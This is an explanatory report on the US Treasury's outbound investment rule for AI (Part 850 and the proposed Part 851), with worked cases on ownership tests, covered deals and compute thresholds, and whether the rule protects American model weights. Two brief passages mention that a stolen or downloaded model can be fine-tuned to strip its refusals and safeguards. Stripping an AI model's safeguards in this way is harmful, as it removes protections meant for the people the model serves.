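# The US outbound investment rule for AI and whether it protects American model weights

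## What the outbound investment rule and model weights are

The outbound investment rule is a US Treasury Department regulation that limits where Americans may invest abroad. It is Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations and has been in force since 2 January 2025. It applies to investments in companies with ties to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. It prohibits some of these investments and allows others but requires the investor to report them to Treasury. In October 2026 Treasury proposed a successor, Part 851, which would ban many AI investments that Part 850 allows, but Part 850 is still the law.

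Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy, and weight security means keeping people from copying or using those files without authority. The outbound investment rule may protect American models by making it harder for Chinese developers to build AI, but it applies to money leaving the United States, and stealing a model's files doesn't require an investment.

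### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first sets these numbers more or less at random. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. The final values are the weights. The weights and a short description of how they fit together make up the whole trained model.

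Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 317 years on a chip that performed 10^15 useful operations a second, or a little under twelve days on ten thousand such chips if nothing broke. The developer therefore has to buy or rent thousands of chips, power them, and pay the engineers who keep them running and who probably ran many smaller experiments first. Part 850 uses training compute as one way to sort AI developers.

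Copying costs almost nothing by comparison. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the copy skips the training run. They still need chips to use the model, though serving a modest number of users takes far fewer than training did. They also don't get the know-how to build the next model, since that knowledge is in people's heads and not in the file. The owner still has the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot recall the copy.

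Someone with a copied model can also change how it behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished weights further on a much smaller set of examples. Companies routinely fine-tune their own models, and someone with a copy can use the same method to remove the refusals that the original developer put in.

Distillation differs from the theft of weights, though people often confuse the two. A developer sends many questions to somebody else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities. The developer never obtains the original's weights and still has to pay for a training run, though a cheaper one than it would otherwise need. Perfect security around the weights would not stop distillation, because an ordinary customer account gives enough access.

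### Three kinds of control

The US government has three separate sets of relevant tools, and much confusion about the outbound rule comes from attributing to it something that one of the other two does.

Inbound review, conducted by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), governs who may buy into an American company. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) describes the CFIUS caseload as a small subset of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions, that could give a foreigner control of a US business and raise security concerns. The Biden White House fact sheet *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Robust Reviews* (2022) pointed to countries that use investment to gain access to sensitive data and technologies. Inbound review is the investment control that bears most directly on model weights,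 because a buyer who controls an AI company would also control its files, including the weights.

Export controls govern which goods, software and technical information may leave the country. An American company that sent its model weights to a customer in Shenzhen would be exporting them in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not the current control lists cover them. It could do so without any investment taking place.

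Outbound investment control governs where Americans may invest, in this case in Chinese companies. Treasury does not clear these deals one by one, as CFIUS does with foreign investments in the US. In its first notice on the subject, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), Treasury expected the parties to determine for themselves whether a deal was prohibited, reportable or neither. Some members of Congress had wanted a case-by-case process, known as a "reverse CFIUS", but did not get it.

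The outbound rule is the newest of the three tools, after CFIUS and export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, early drafts of the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which strengthened CFIUS in 2018, also covered outbound investment. Legislators and officials weakened or cut those provisions, partly under pressure from business, and Congress reformed export controls instead. By 2023 Treasury was arguing that the existing tools did not sufficiently address the risk from US investments that help countries of concern build military and surveillance capabilities. The outbound rule is meant to address that risk.

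### From executive order to proposed replacement

On 9 August 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), without waiting for Congress. He relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign economic dealings after declaring a national emergency. He declared one and told Treasury to write rules that require notification of transactions that may contribute to the threat and prohibit those that pose a "particularly acute" one.

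Treasury took a little under fifteen months to finalize the rule. It asked for comments the day Biden signed the order and received 60 letters. It issued a full draft on 21 June 2024 and received more than 40. Treasury lists the final rule as issued on 28 October 2024. The Federal Register published it on 15 November 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025, eighteen days before Biden left office.

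The Trump administration kept the programme and looked for ways to widen it. US law firm Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker* summarises a presidential directive to consider new or expanded restrictions on investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, hypersonics and several other fields.

Congress then passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Part 850 rests on a declared emergency that the president has to renew every year, as Trump last did on 3 August 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2026). The COINS Act needs no emergency, but under section 8505 it lapses seven years after enactment, in December 2032 (CustomsMobile, *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*). Congress also authorised $150 million a year for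 the first two fiscal years to run the programme, and added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern. The law firm Steptoe expects the longer list to matter little to most investors, because heavy sanctions already target those five.

The COINS Act requires the Secretary of the Treasury to issue notification rules within 450 days but only permits the Secretary to prohibit transactions in prohibited technology. The text that AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, holds as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) uses "shall" for the notification rules and "may" for the prohibitions. Treasury's announcement of its proposal, which Newsroom America reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes the law as directing the Secretary to issue regulations that require notice of some transactions and prohibit others.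 If the final version of Part 851 bans investment in nearly every Chinese AI developer, that will be Treasury's choice, and a later Secretary could choose differently without a new law.

The 450-day deadline falls on 13 March 2027. The Treasury Department issued its proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it four days later. Comments close on 7 December 2026, which leaves 96 days to read them and finish the rule. That is tight but possible, since in 2024 Treasury issued a final rule 85 days after comments closed.

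The proposal also renames AI systems "super intelligence" or SI systems. The label follows a separate executive order, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The firm's lawyers warn that the name is misleading because the ban would apply to any such system, however weak.

None of this had become law as of 25 November 2026, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026) still described a proposal with no fixed effective date. It also notes that Part 850 would continue to govern everything done between 2 January 2025 and the day a new rule replaces it, so the change would not excuse an investor who breaks the current rule now.

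### The threat the order names

In his order, Biden argued that the Chinese government has a long-term strategy for advancing technologies that matter to its military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber operations. He said it has removed the barriers between civilian and military industry, so a commercial advance can become a military one. In his view, American investors speed up commercial advances with money and with what the order calls intangible benefits, such as managerial help and contacts. He concluded that the United States should stop some of that investment and monitor the rest.

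Treasury explained the middle step in its 2023 notice, arguing that Chinese authorities seek to direct companies to obtain technologies for national security purposes and to compel them to share what they have with the military and security services. Biden named more sophisticated weapons and codebreaking as harms, and Treasury added faster military decisions and mass surveillance.

This argument concerns technology that Chinese companies develop with American help, not technology they steal. The words "theft", "steal", "espionage" and "model weights" don't appear in the order. The closest it comes to mentioning theft is in the opening paragraph, where Biden found that these countries seek military dominance partly by "acquiring and diverting the world's cutting-edge technologies". "Acquiring" could fairly easily include stealing weights, but the sections that instruct Treasury deal with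 transactions by American investors and contain no instructions about other ways of acquiring technology. When Trump renewed the emergency in 2026, his notice left the phrase out.

Congress used much the same terms in section 8504, where it said the Act was meant to prevent countries of concern "from exploiting United States capital". Section 8521 does mention acquisition, since it requires Treasury to report on technologies that would be dangerous if a country of concern "developed or acquired" them. But when Congress told the administration to encourage allies to adopt similar laws, it limited the effort to the "exclusive purpose of preventing the development of prohibited technologies". That wording doesn't strictly define the purpose of the American law, but it would be odd for Congress to want allied laws to have a narrower aim.

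Legislators did worry about technology leaving the US. The Congressional Research Service traces the debate back to 2016 and attributes it partly to concern about the transfer of US technology and know-how. It also describes Chinese policies that make foreign firms hand technology to local ones as a condition of doing business there. But legislators had in mind companies giving up technology as part of a deal, which is a different problem from a break-in. The final rule, the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), has the same emphasis. It reports that a commenter stressed how hard it is to counter unwanted transfer of emerging technologies, while Treasury described its own focus as investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits".

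None of this settles whether the rule protects American weights, because a law can have effects its authors never mentioned. That question has two parts that need different evidence.

One part of the question is whether weights ever move from an American company to a Chinese developer through a deal that the rule prohibits. A joint venture in which the American partner contributes a model might be such a deal, but stealing weights from a hacked server is not. Comparing the rule's definitions with the known ways that weights get out mostly answers this.

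The other part is whether losing American capital changes what the people who want the weights can do, or how badly they want to do it. A Chinese developer with less money may be less able to run a stolen model at scale. It may also have more reason to steal one, since copying a model avoids development expenses it can no longer afford. The regulation itself doesn't show which effect is larger. That depends on how much American money Chinese developers were getting, what they could replace it with, and whether the people capable of stealing weights depend on investors at all.

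## Which investors, companies and deals the rule covers

Part 850 can protect American model weights only through the deals it covers. It covers a deal only if the investor is a US person, the company on the other side is a covered foreign person, the deal is of a listed kind, and the investor knew, or had reason to know, the relevant facts when it closed. Americans who help a foreign buyer can still have duties even when the purchase is not covered.

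Suppose a venture capital fund registered in Delaware and run from California wants to buy 8 percent of a Shanghai company that trains language models.

### The investor

Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) says the current definition of a US person covers US citizens and lawful permanent residents anywhere in the world, entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and any person in the United States. The fund is a US person because it is organised under Delaware law, regardless of who invested in it. An American living in Lisbon is also a US person, as is a Canadian while she is in New York. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not, because it is a separate company under foreign law, but its American parent has duties relating to the subsidiary's actions.

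### The target

The Treasury Department's 2024 rule defines a covered foreign person mainly as "a person of a country of concern that engages in a covered activity". Whether an AI developer's work is a covered activity depends mostly on how much training compute it used and what its models are for. If the Shanghai developer does covered work, the fund then has to decide whether the developer is a "person of a country of concern". Treasury wrote separate tests for people, companies and the state.

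A Chinese citizen or permanent resident meets the definition unless he or she is also a US citizen or permanent resident. A company meets it if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, or if its principal place of business is there, meaning the main location from which management directs, controls or coordinates its activities. The Shanghai developer meets all three conditions, though any one is enough. The Chinese government also meets the definition, as does any company in which it holds at least half of the votes, board voting power or equity, or whose management it can direct by contract or otherwise.

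The rule also covers an entity in any country if Chinese individuals, companies and state bodies together hold at least 50 percent of its voting interest, its board's voting power, or its equity. Their holdings are added together even if the owners have no connection to one another. A Singapore company therefore counts if a Chinese founder has 30 percent and an unrelated Hong Kong company has 20 percent. The same test applies to companies that such an entity owns. If the Singapore company owns half of a company in Dubai, the Dubai company counts too, although the Chinese holders' indirect share of it is only a quarter.

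If the Shanghai developer moves to Singapore after the fund has bought its 8 percent, the move doesn't make an unlawful purchase lawful, because the definition depends on what the buyer knew "at the time of the acquisition".

The fund wants another 4 percent, though, and has to apply the tests again before buying it. The company's registration, headquarters and managers are now in Singapore, so all three location tests place it there. But its founders, who are still Chinese citizens, own 40 percent, and a venture fund in Shanghai owns another 15 percent. Chinese owners therefore hold 55 percent, so the company is still a person of a country of concern despite the move.

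Then the company issues new shares that give investors from the Gulf a fifth of it. Every older holding shrinks by a fifth, which reduces the Chinese share to 44 percent. If votes and board seats are proportional to shares, the ownership test no longer covers the company. The founders may still run it exactly as they did in Shanghai, but Part 850's test for who directs a company's management applies only to direction by the Chinese government.

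### Holding companies

The Singapore company could still be a covered foreign person because of its interests in China. Part 850 includes any company that has a board seat on, a voting or equity interest in, or a contractual power to direct a Chinese company doing covered work, if the Chinese company accounts for more than 50 percent of any one of its own revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses.

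The two spending measures matter most for AI developers, which often spend heavily before they earn much. Say the Singapore company kept a subsidiary in Shanghai that trains its models. The company earns nine-tenths of its revenue from customers in Southeast Asia, but 60 percent of its operating expenses are the subsidiary's salaries and computing bills. Those expenses make the company a covered foreign person.

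A company with several such Chinese holdings adds them together, counting each one that accounts for at least $50,000 a year on the measure in question. It leaves smaller amounts out of the Chinese share but still includes them in its total. The figures should come from the latest audited accounts. If there are none, the investor may use unaudited accounts, then an independent appraisal, then a good-faith estimate.

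To fall outside the rule, a developer would therefore have to move its registration and managers out of China, bring Chinese ownership below half, and do at least half of its earning and spending outside any Chinese unit that does covered work. That would take a lot of reorganizing, but a company with rich foreign backers could manage it, and its founders could keep control and continue to use what they know.

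### The deal

Part 850 lists six kinds of covered transaction, which a US person may carry out directly or through an intermediary:

1. Acquiring equity, or a contingent equity interest, in a covered foreign person. A contingent interest is one that can turn into shares later, such as a convertible note.
2. Lending to a covered foreign person, if the loan gives the lender a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that a shareholder would normally have and a lender would not.
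3. Converting a contingent interest into equity, if the investor acquired that interest on or after 2 January 2025.
4. Acquiring, leasing or developing operations, land or other assets in China, if the investor knows or plans that the result will be a new covered foreign person or a Chinese company's entry into covered work. Lawyers call this a greenfield investment when it starts from nothing.
5. Entering a joint venture with a Chinese person, anywhere in the world, if the investor knows that the venture will do covered work or plans to.
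6. Taking a stake as a limited partner (an investor who puts up money but doesn't manage the fund) in a non-US fund, if the investor knows that the fund will likely invest in a Chinese chip, quantum or AI company, and the fund then makes a deal that would be a covered transaction for a US person.

The 8 percent purchase is the first kind of deal. The definition has no minimum size, so a 0.8 percent purchase would also count. However, separate exceptions exclude some deals, including many purchases of listed shares.

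Buying a convertible note and converting it are separate events, and the investor has to check each time whether the company is covered. If the Delaware fund had bought a note while the developer was in Shanghai, the purchase would have been a covered transaction, but converting the note after the developer had truly left China would not have been. Treasury considered covering only the purchase, which would have meant less paperwork, but it covered both because it wanted to see how often such notes convert.

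The rule doesn't cover an ordinary bank loan, even when the borrower pledges shares as security. If the borrower defaults and the lender takes the shares, the lender has acquired equity, which the rule can cover. It doesn't cover the acquisition if the borrower pledged the shares before 2 January 2025, or if the lender didn't know when it made the loan that the shares were in a covered foreign person.

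The rule can cover greenfield projects and joint ventures that involve no existing Chinese AI company. An American firm that sets up its own model lab in Shanghai creates a covered foreign person, because the new subsidiary is a Chinese company doing covered work, though an exception may apply to some dealings between a parent and its subsidiary. In a joint venture, Part 850 treats the Chinese partner as a covered foreign person because it takes part, even if it is a property company that has never trained a model. A joint venture is the listed deal in which an American partner would most naturally contribute its own models.

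The rule covers the sixth kind of deal because a foreign fund isn't a US person. If the Americans had invested in the Delaware fund, that fund would have had to apply the rule to its own purchases. A foreign-managed fund in the Cayman Islands has no such duty, so Treasury put one on the Americans who invest in it.

### What the investor knew

Buying shares in a covered foreign person is a covered transaction only if the buyer knows that the company is one. An investor who makes an honest mistake after a proper inquiry therefore doesn't violate the rule. But "knows" covers actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability that something is true, and "reason to know" it. If an investor doesn't make a reasonable and diligent inquiry before the deal, Treasury may conclude that it had reason to know what it didn't find out.

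Treasury judges an investor's inquiry on several factors, none of which is decisive on its own. It considers what the investor asked the company, what contractual assurances the investor got or tried to get, and whether the investor looked for non-public information and checked the answers against public sources and commercial databases. Deliberately avoiding a fact or ignoring warning signs, such as evasive replies, counts against the investor.

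Before buying its further 4 percent, the Delaware fund would need to know the citizenship and residence of the Singapore company's shareholders, where its managers work, and how much money goes through the Shanghai subsidiary. Suppose the company won't say who is behind a 7 percent holding in the British Virgin Islands. Chinese owners already have 44 percent, so that holding could take the total to 51, and Treasury could hold it against the fund if the fund bought without an answer. If the fund inquires properly, buys, and only later learns that the holder is Chinese, it must promptly notify Treasury.

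In 2024 Treasury expected about 318 potentially covered deals a year and estimated that the extra diligence would probably take no more than 40 person-hours for each. Forty hours seems low for a company with owners in several countries, and Treasury acknowledged that some deals, such as indirect ones, could take longer.

### Nobody approves the deal

After this work, the fund still can't get a ruling from Treasury on whether the rule covers its deal, so it has to judge that itself. The Secretary can exempt a covered transaction in the national interest, case by case, but an investor applies for an exemption to get permission for a covered deal, not to find out whether the deal is covered.

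Hard cases, such as the Singapore company at 44 percent, therefore go to the buyer's own lawyers, whose client usually wants the deal to happen. The knowledge standard does give buyers a reason to investigate carefully, since a fund that decides wrongly after a thin inquiry can't plead ignorance. But nobody has to report a deal that the buyer has judged to be outside the rule, so Treasury can only find it by other means. Treasury monitors the market for prohibited and unreported investments, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

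### Americans at foreign funds

Suppose a London fund buys the 8 percent while the developer is still in Shanghai. No American owns or controls the fund, so it isn't a US person, and Part 850 doesn't stop it from buying. But the partner who leads the deal is an American who has lived in London for twenty years.

Part 850 prohibits a US person from "knowingly directing" a transaction that she knows would be prohibited if a US person engaged in it. She therefore can't lead the purchase if the developer's work puts it in the prohibited class, though her British colleagues can still make it if she stays out of the decision. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the ban on directing currently applies only to prohibited deals, so if the developer's work is only notifiable, she can lead the purchase without reporting it to Treasury. The ban fits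 Treasury's stated concern, because American contacts and managerial help can reach a Chinese company through a fund whose money is entirely European.

The duties are heavier if an American controls the fund. Part 850 calls a foreign company or fund a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person is its parent. A parent holds more than 50 percent of the entity's votes or of its board's voting power, is its general partner or managing member, or, if the entity is a pooled fund, is its investment adviser. An American adviser can therefore be the parent of a Cayman fund without owning any of it.

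When ownership runs through several layers of companies, the calculation depends on who controls each layer. Suppose an American company holds 60 percent of an Irish company, which holds 60 percent of a company in Dubai. The American company is the Irish company's parent, so the full 60 percent stake in the Dubai company counts as the American company's own, making it that company's parent too. If it held only 40 percent of the Irish company, its holding in the Dubai company would be 40 percent of 60 percent, or 24 percent. An additional direct stake of 27 percent would bring its total to 51 percent and make it the Dubai company's parent.

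The American parent must notify Treasury of its controlled foreign entity's notifiable transactions and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the entity from making any transaction that the rule would prohibit for a US person. The rule also covers small deals. The first penalty under the programme followed an unreported AI investment of roughly $92,000, and Dechert reads the penalty as a warning to managers to monitor what their controlled foreign entities buy.

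### Benchmark and Manus

Benchmark Capital, an American venture firm, invested in Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. On 9 May 2025, four months after Part 850 took effect, the news site Semafor reported that Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to the company. Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, and Treasury struggled to justify its review after that, according to Rhodium Group.

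Rhodium doesn't explain what made the case difficult, but the text of Part 850 suggests several possibilities. If Benchmark bought its stake while Manus still had its registration or its managers in China, a later move could not exempt the purchase. If Manus had already left, Treasury would have had to show that Chinese owners held at least half of it, that its managers were still running it from China, or that most of its earning or spending went through a Chinese unit doing covered work. Such facts about a private company can be hard to establish from outside. Treasury would also have had to show that the work was on the list of covered activities, and that Benchmark knew enough or should have. Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme on 7 October 2026, so the review can't have ended in a penalty before then.

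Treasury had found it hard to show that Manus was still Chinese after the move, but Beijing had enough control over the company to block its acquisition by Meta in April 2026 (Lim and Loo 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*). Less than two months later, Beijing announced outbound investment rules, effective on 1 July, that restrict such deals.

That supports the worry that a company can relocate and still be within Beijing's reach. It doesn't show that Manus met Part 850's test for government control, because the test concerns the power to direct a company's management, and a veto over a sale is a regulator's power.

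### How the proposal would change the tests

Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) notes that much of the proposed Part 851 mirrors the existing rule. But the proposal would make it harder for a company to stop counting as Chinese, a change that Rhodium thinks is likely meant to prevent another case like Manus.

One change in Part 851 is a test of "control or direction", which would cover any entity whose management a Chinese person can direct "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Part 850 already applies these words to the Chinese government, and the proposal would extend them to every Chinese company, citizen and permanent resident. The Singapore developer with 44 percent Chinese ownership would be a covered foreign person again if its founders, who are Chinese citizens, could still direct its management.

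The other change would broaden "principal place of business" to include the location of a company's main business activities, wherever its headquarters are. A developer with its executives in Singapore and its engineers in Shanghai could then count as Chinese without any calculation of its operating expenses. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) describes a related change that would expand the definition of developing a technology to include work done through or together with affiliates. A Singapore company could then no longer easily argue that its sister company in Shanghai had trained the model.

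Lawyers don't quite agree on how much the ownership tests would change. Akin's summary mentions lower ownership and control thresholds. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* describes a definition that tracks Part 850, including the 50 percent test. Both may be right if Akin is referring to the new test of direction, which has no percentage.

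The lack of a percentage is also the test's main drawback. Investors can add up shareholdings, but it is much harder to establish who can direct a company's management "or otherwise". As Rhodium describes it, the test might even cover a start-up in Toronto that has Canadian owners and staff and little in common with Manus, because its chief executive is a Chinese citizen. Treasury may narrow the wording before the rule is final, but the proposed version would rely more on investors' judgement in the cases where that judgement is least reliable.

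Treasury's proposed help for investors includes confidential, non-binding feedback on particular deals and anonymised public guidance, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program*. Members of the public could submit confidential evidence that a company is a covered foreign person, and Treasury might publish a database of such companies. Investors would still decide for themselves, but one factor in assessing their diligence would be whether they considered information that Treasury provided.

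The COINS Act's longer list of countries includes Venezuela only "under the Maduro regime", which the proposal notes no longer exists. The United States recognised Delcy Rodríguez as head of state on 5 March 2026, and her government is not covered.

Finally, the proposal would extend "knowingly directing" to notifiable transactions. An American executive at a foreign company would have to notify Treasury personally of any such deal she directs, which Rhodium expects to complicate how executives recuse themselves. This duty would hardly affect AI deals, since Akin finds that the proposal leaves no notifiable class for AI. Under Part 850, the American partner in London can lead a purchase of shares in a Chinese AI developer whose work is notifiable or not listed. The proposed ban on AI investment would keep her out of nearly all such deals, though her British colleagues could still make them.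 Rhodium expects Washington to respond to that kind of imbalance by pressing its trading partners to adopt matching controls.

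## Compute thresholds and end uses: how the rule sorts AI developers

The Delaware fund has established that the Shanghai developer is Chinese and that buying 8 percent of it is a type of deal the rule lists. It still has to find out what kind of AI the company develops. That determines whether the fund can buy the stake without notifying Treasury, must notify Treasury, or can't buy it at all.

Part 850 classifies developers by how much computation they used to train a system and by what the system is for. Meeting either test is enough to put a company in a class. In 2024 the Treasury Department said it wanted to cover AI that could pose significant national security risks without broadly capturing systems meant only for consumers or other civilian users.

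The rule's definition of an AI system does almost nothing to sort developers. It covers machine-based systems that use data inputs to perform certain functions, wording that Treasury took from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It also covers any software, hardware, application or tool that runs wholly or partly on such a system, so a shopping app with a chatbot counts. Several commenters asked for a narrower definition, and one wanted to exclude medical AI. Treasury deliberately kept the definition broad and relied on the compute and end-use tests to exclude harmless systems.

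### The classes in Part 850

A company falls into a class if it develops a system that meets any of that class's tests.

| Class | Test | The system |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Training compute | Took more than 10^25 operations to train |
| Prohibited | Training compute, biology | Took more than 10^24 operations to train, using mainly biological sequence data |
| Prohibited | End use | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by its developer for such use |
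| Prohibited | US government lists | Meets any notifiable test below, and its developer is on one of several lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List |
| Notifiable | Training compute | Took more than 10^23 operations to train |
| Notifiable | End use | Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, though not exclusively |
| Notifiable | End use | Intended by its developer for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
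| Neither | | Meets none of these tests |

Biological sequence data records things like the order of the letters in DNA. Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Military uses include weapons design, and Treasury clarified that this covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Part 850 also mentions features that could contribute to mass surveillance, such as image recognition and location tracking. Commenters feared that any company with an image-recognition product would automatically count, so Treasury reworded the passage to clarify that these were only examples.

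### Where the numbers came from

In its June 2024 draft, Treasury proposed three possible thresholds for notification (10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations) and three for prohibition (10^24, 10^25 or 10^26). It chose 10^23 for notification and 10^25 for prohibition.

Several commenters wanted the prohibition to start at 10^26 operations, which would have matched the 2023 executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already taken 10^25 operations to train. Treasury considered the likely growth in training compute and the number and origin of models at each level. It concluded that 10^25 covered a number of Chinese models with the scale and capability to matter for national security. It selected 10^23 partly by counting the publicly known Chinese models that threshold would cover.

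The thresholds reflect what Chinese developers had built by 2024, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold without doing anything unusual among their competitors. Treasury expected this, and Part 850 requires the Secretary to assess periodically whether the thresholds still work and to update them by public notice where appropriate.

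The lower threshold for biology was more contentious. One commenter supported it, another thought separate rules on biological data would work better, and a third wanted to require only notification because the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive. Treasury adopted the prohibition anyway. The lower threshold applies only if the training data is "primarily" biological, so a developer that used slightly more ordinary text than sequence data could train with ten times as much compute before the compute test prohibited investment in it.

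### Designed for and intended for

In reply to a commenter, Treasury said that "designed to be used" and "intended to be used" have different meanings. A developer designs a system for a use if it has that use in mind while developing the system, including during research. A developer intends a system for a use if it means the system to serve that use, whether or not it built the system for that purpose.

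Suppose the Shanghai developer trained a language model to answer customers' questions and later agreed to supply it to a security agency that reads intercepted messages on a large scale. The fund couldn't invest, however little compute the model took to train, because the developer now intends the model to be used for surveillance, even though it was designed for another purpose.

The distinction works less well for military systems. Investment is notifiable if a developer designs a system partly for military use, but prohibited if the developer intends the system for military use. Most companies that design something for military use presumably intend it to be used that way. That leaves the notifiable category with systems whose developer considered a possible military use but hasn't decided to pursue it. Treasury's explanation refers to "potential" military use when it defines design,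 but there can't be many such systems, and an investor would find it hard to prove that a particular system was one of them.

Commenters complained that investors couldn't tell "designed" from "exclusively designed". One suggested replacing the design test for notification with "may be used", which would have covered far more systems but spared investors from judging a developer's purpose. Treasury kept its wording and listed evidence investors could consider: who funds the developer, who its customers are, how far it has customised the model, how the model performed in tests, and what data it used.

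Treasury conceded that design intent can be hard to establish, especially in young companies, and said that the compute threshold would sometimes make the question unnecessary. If the Shanghai model took more than 10^23 operations to train, the fund knows that it must at least notify Treasury. But it still has to ask about military and surveillance uses, because either could make the purchase prohibited rather than notifiable. The fund can skip that question only if the model took more than 10^25 operations, since the purchase is then prohibited whatever the model's intended use.

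For cybersecurity and robots, the test is only the developer's intended use, with few exceptions for benign uses. Commenters asked Treasury to separate tools that defend networks from tools that attack them, and to exempt medical robots and cars. Treasury declined to exempt medical or automotive uses because it wanted to see investments in technology that could have civilian and military uses. A Chinese company that develops the AI for a surgical robot is therefore in the notifiable class, even if the model is tiny.

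### Estimating training compute

The fund can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each of its weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per weight. Training then has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This takes about twice as much work, because the computer makes two calculations of similar size at each layer: one passes the error back to the layer before, and the other finds the change for each weight. That adds four operations, for a total of six:

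training compute ≈ 6 × weights in use × training tokens

The formula leaves out some smaller sources of computation, but it is accurate enough to distinguish 10^24 operations from 10^25. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the notification threshold. Training it on 2.4 trillion tokens would have put it just above. The notifiable class therefore starts with fairly small language models.

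Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. The formula takes the number of active weights, meaning those the model uses for a given token.

Suppose the Shanghai developer's model has 600 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is 36 times the notification threshold and a little over a third of the prohibition threshold, so on compute alone the fund can buy but must notify Treasury. If its lawyers mistakenly used all 600 billion weights, they would get 5.4 × 10^25 and tell the fund the purchase was prohibited.

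The fund can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time the developer ran them. Suppose the developer ran 3,000 chips for 45 days, each with a top speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would have performed 2.3 × 10^25 operations, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If they averaged 30 percent of their top speed, the total was 7 × 10^24, and the purchase is notifiable. If they averaged 50 percent, the total was 1.2 × 10^25, and the fund can't buy. Someone outside the company is unlikely to know the percentage.

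Errors like this usually don't matter, because the upper limit of the notifiable range is a hundred times the lower limit. An investor who estimates 10^24 operations can be off by a factor of five in either direction and still classify the company correctly. Near 10^25, the same error could lead the investor to mistake a prohibited deal for a legal one, or the reverse.

### Building on someone else's model

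So far the Shanghai company has trained its own model, but many AI companies start from a model that somebody else trained, often one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Part 850 covers such a company only if it "develops" an AI system.

"Developing" includes any stage before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes. It also includes "substantive" modification of a third party's product. Treasury added "substantive" to the final rule after a commenter worried about companies that merely configure or test technology they have bought. Changing a product to improve or repurpose its capabilities counts, as does removing the safeguards from someone else's AI model, but routine maintenance and repair don't.

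A Shanghai retailer that uses an unmodified American model in its shopping app isn't developing an AI system. If it fine-tunes the model to give medical advice and sells the result, it is a developer. Part 850 makes an exception for a company that fine-tunes or otherwise customises somebody else's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use. The exception doesn't apply to military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or to digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots. Ordinary cybersecurity isn't on that list, so adapting a model to defend a company's own network doesn't by itself make it a covered developer.

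Once a company qualifies as a developer, the fund needs to know whose compute to count. Suppose an American company trained a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and published the weights. A start-up in Hangzhou fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of legal documents and sells it to law firms. The fine-tuning took about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/15,000 of the compute used in the original training and well below any threshold.

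A commenter asked Treasury to prevent developers from undercounting compute when they combine smaller models or learn from other models. Treasury answered that the thresholds refer to the aggregate compute behind a system, and that developers should add up the compute when their systems are "derived from, or are a combination of, other AI systems". That passage doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it's hard to argue that a fine-tuned model isn't derived from the original. On that reading, the Hangzhou start-up develops a system that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and Americans can't invest in it, even if it has only four employees and a few rented chips.

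The compute used to train the American model counts toward the start-up's legal model, but the American model's end uses do not. Treasury wants investors to assess the end use of each version or adaptation separately, because a later version may have a different purpose.

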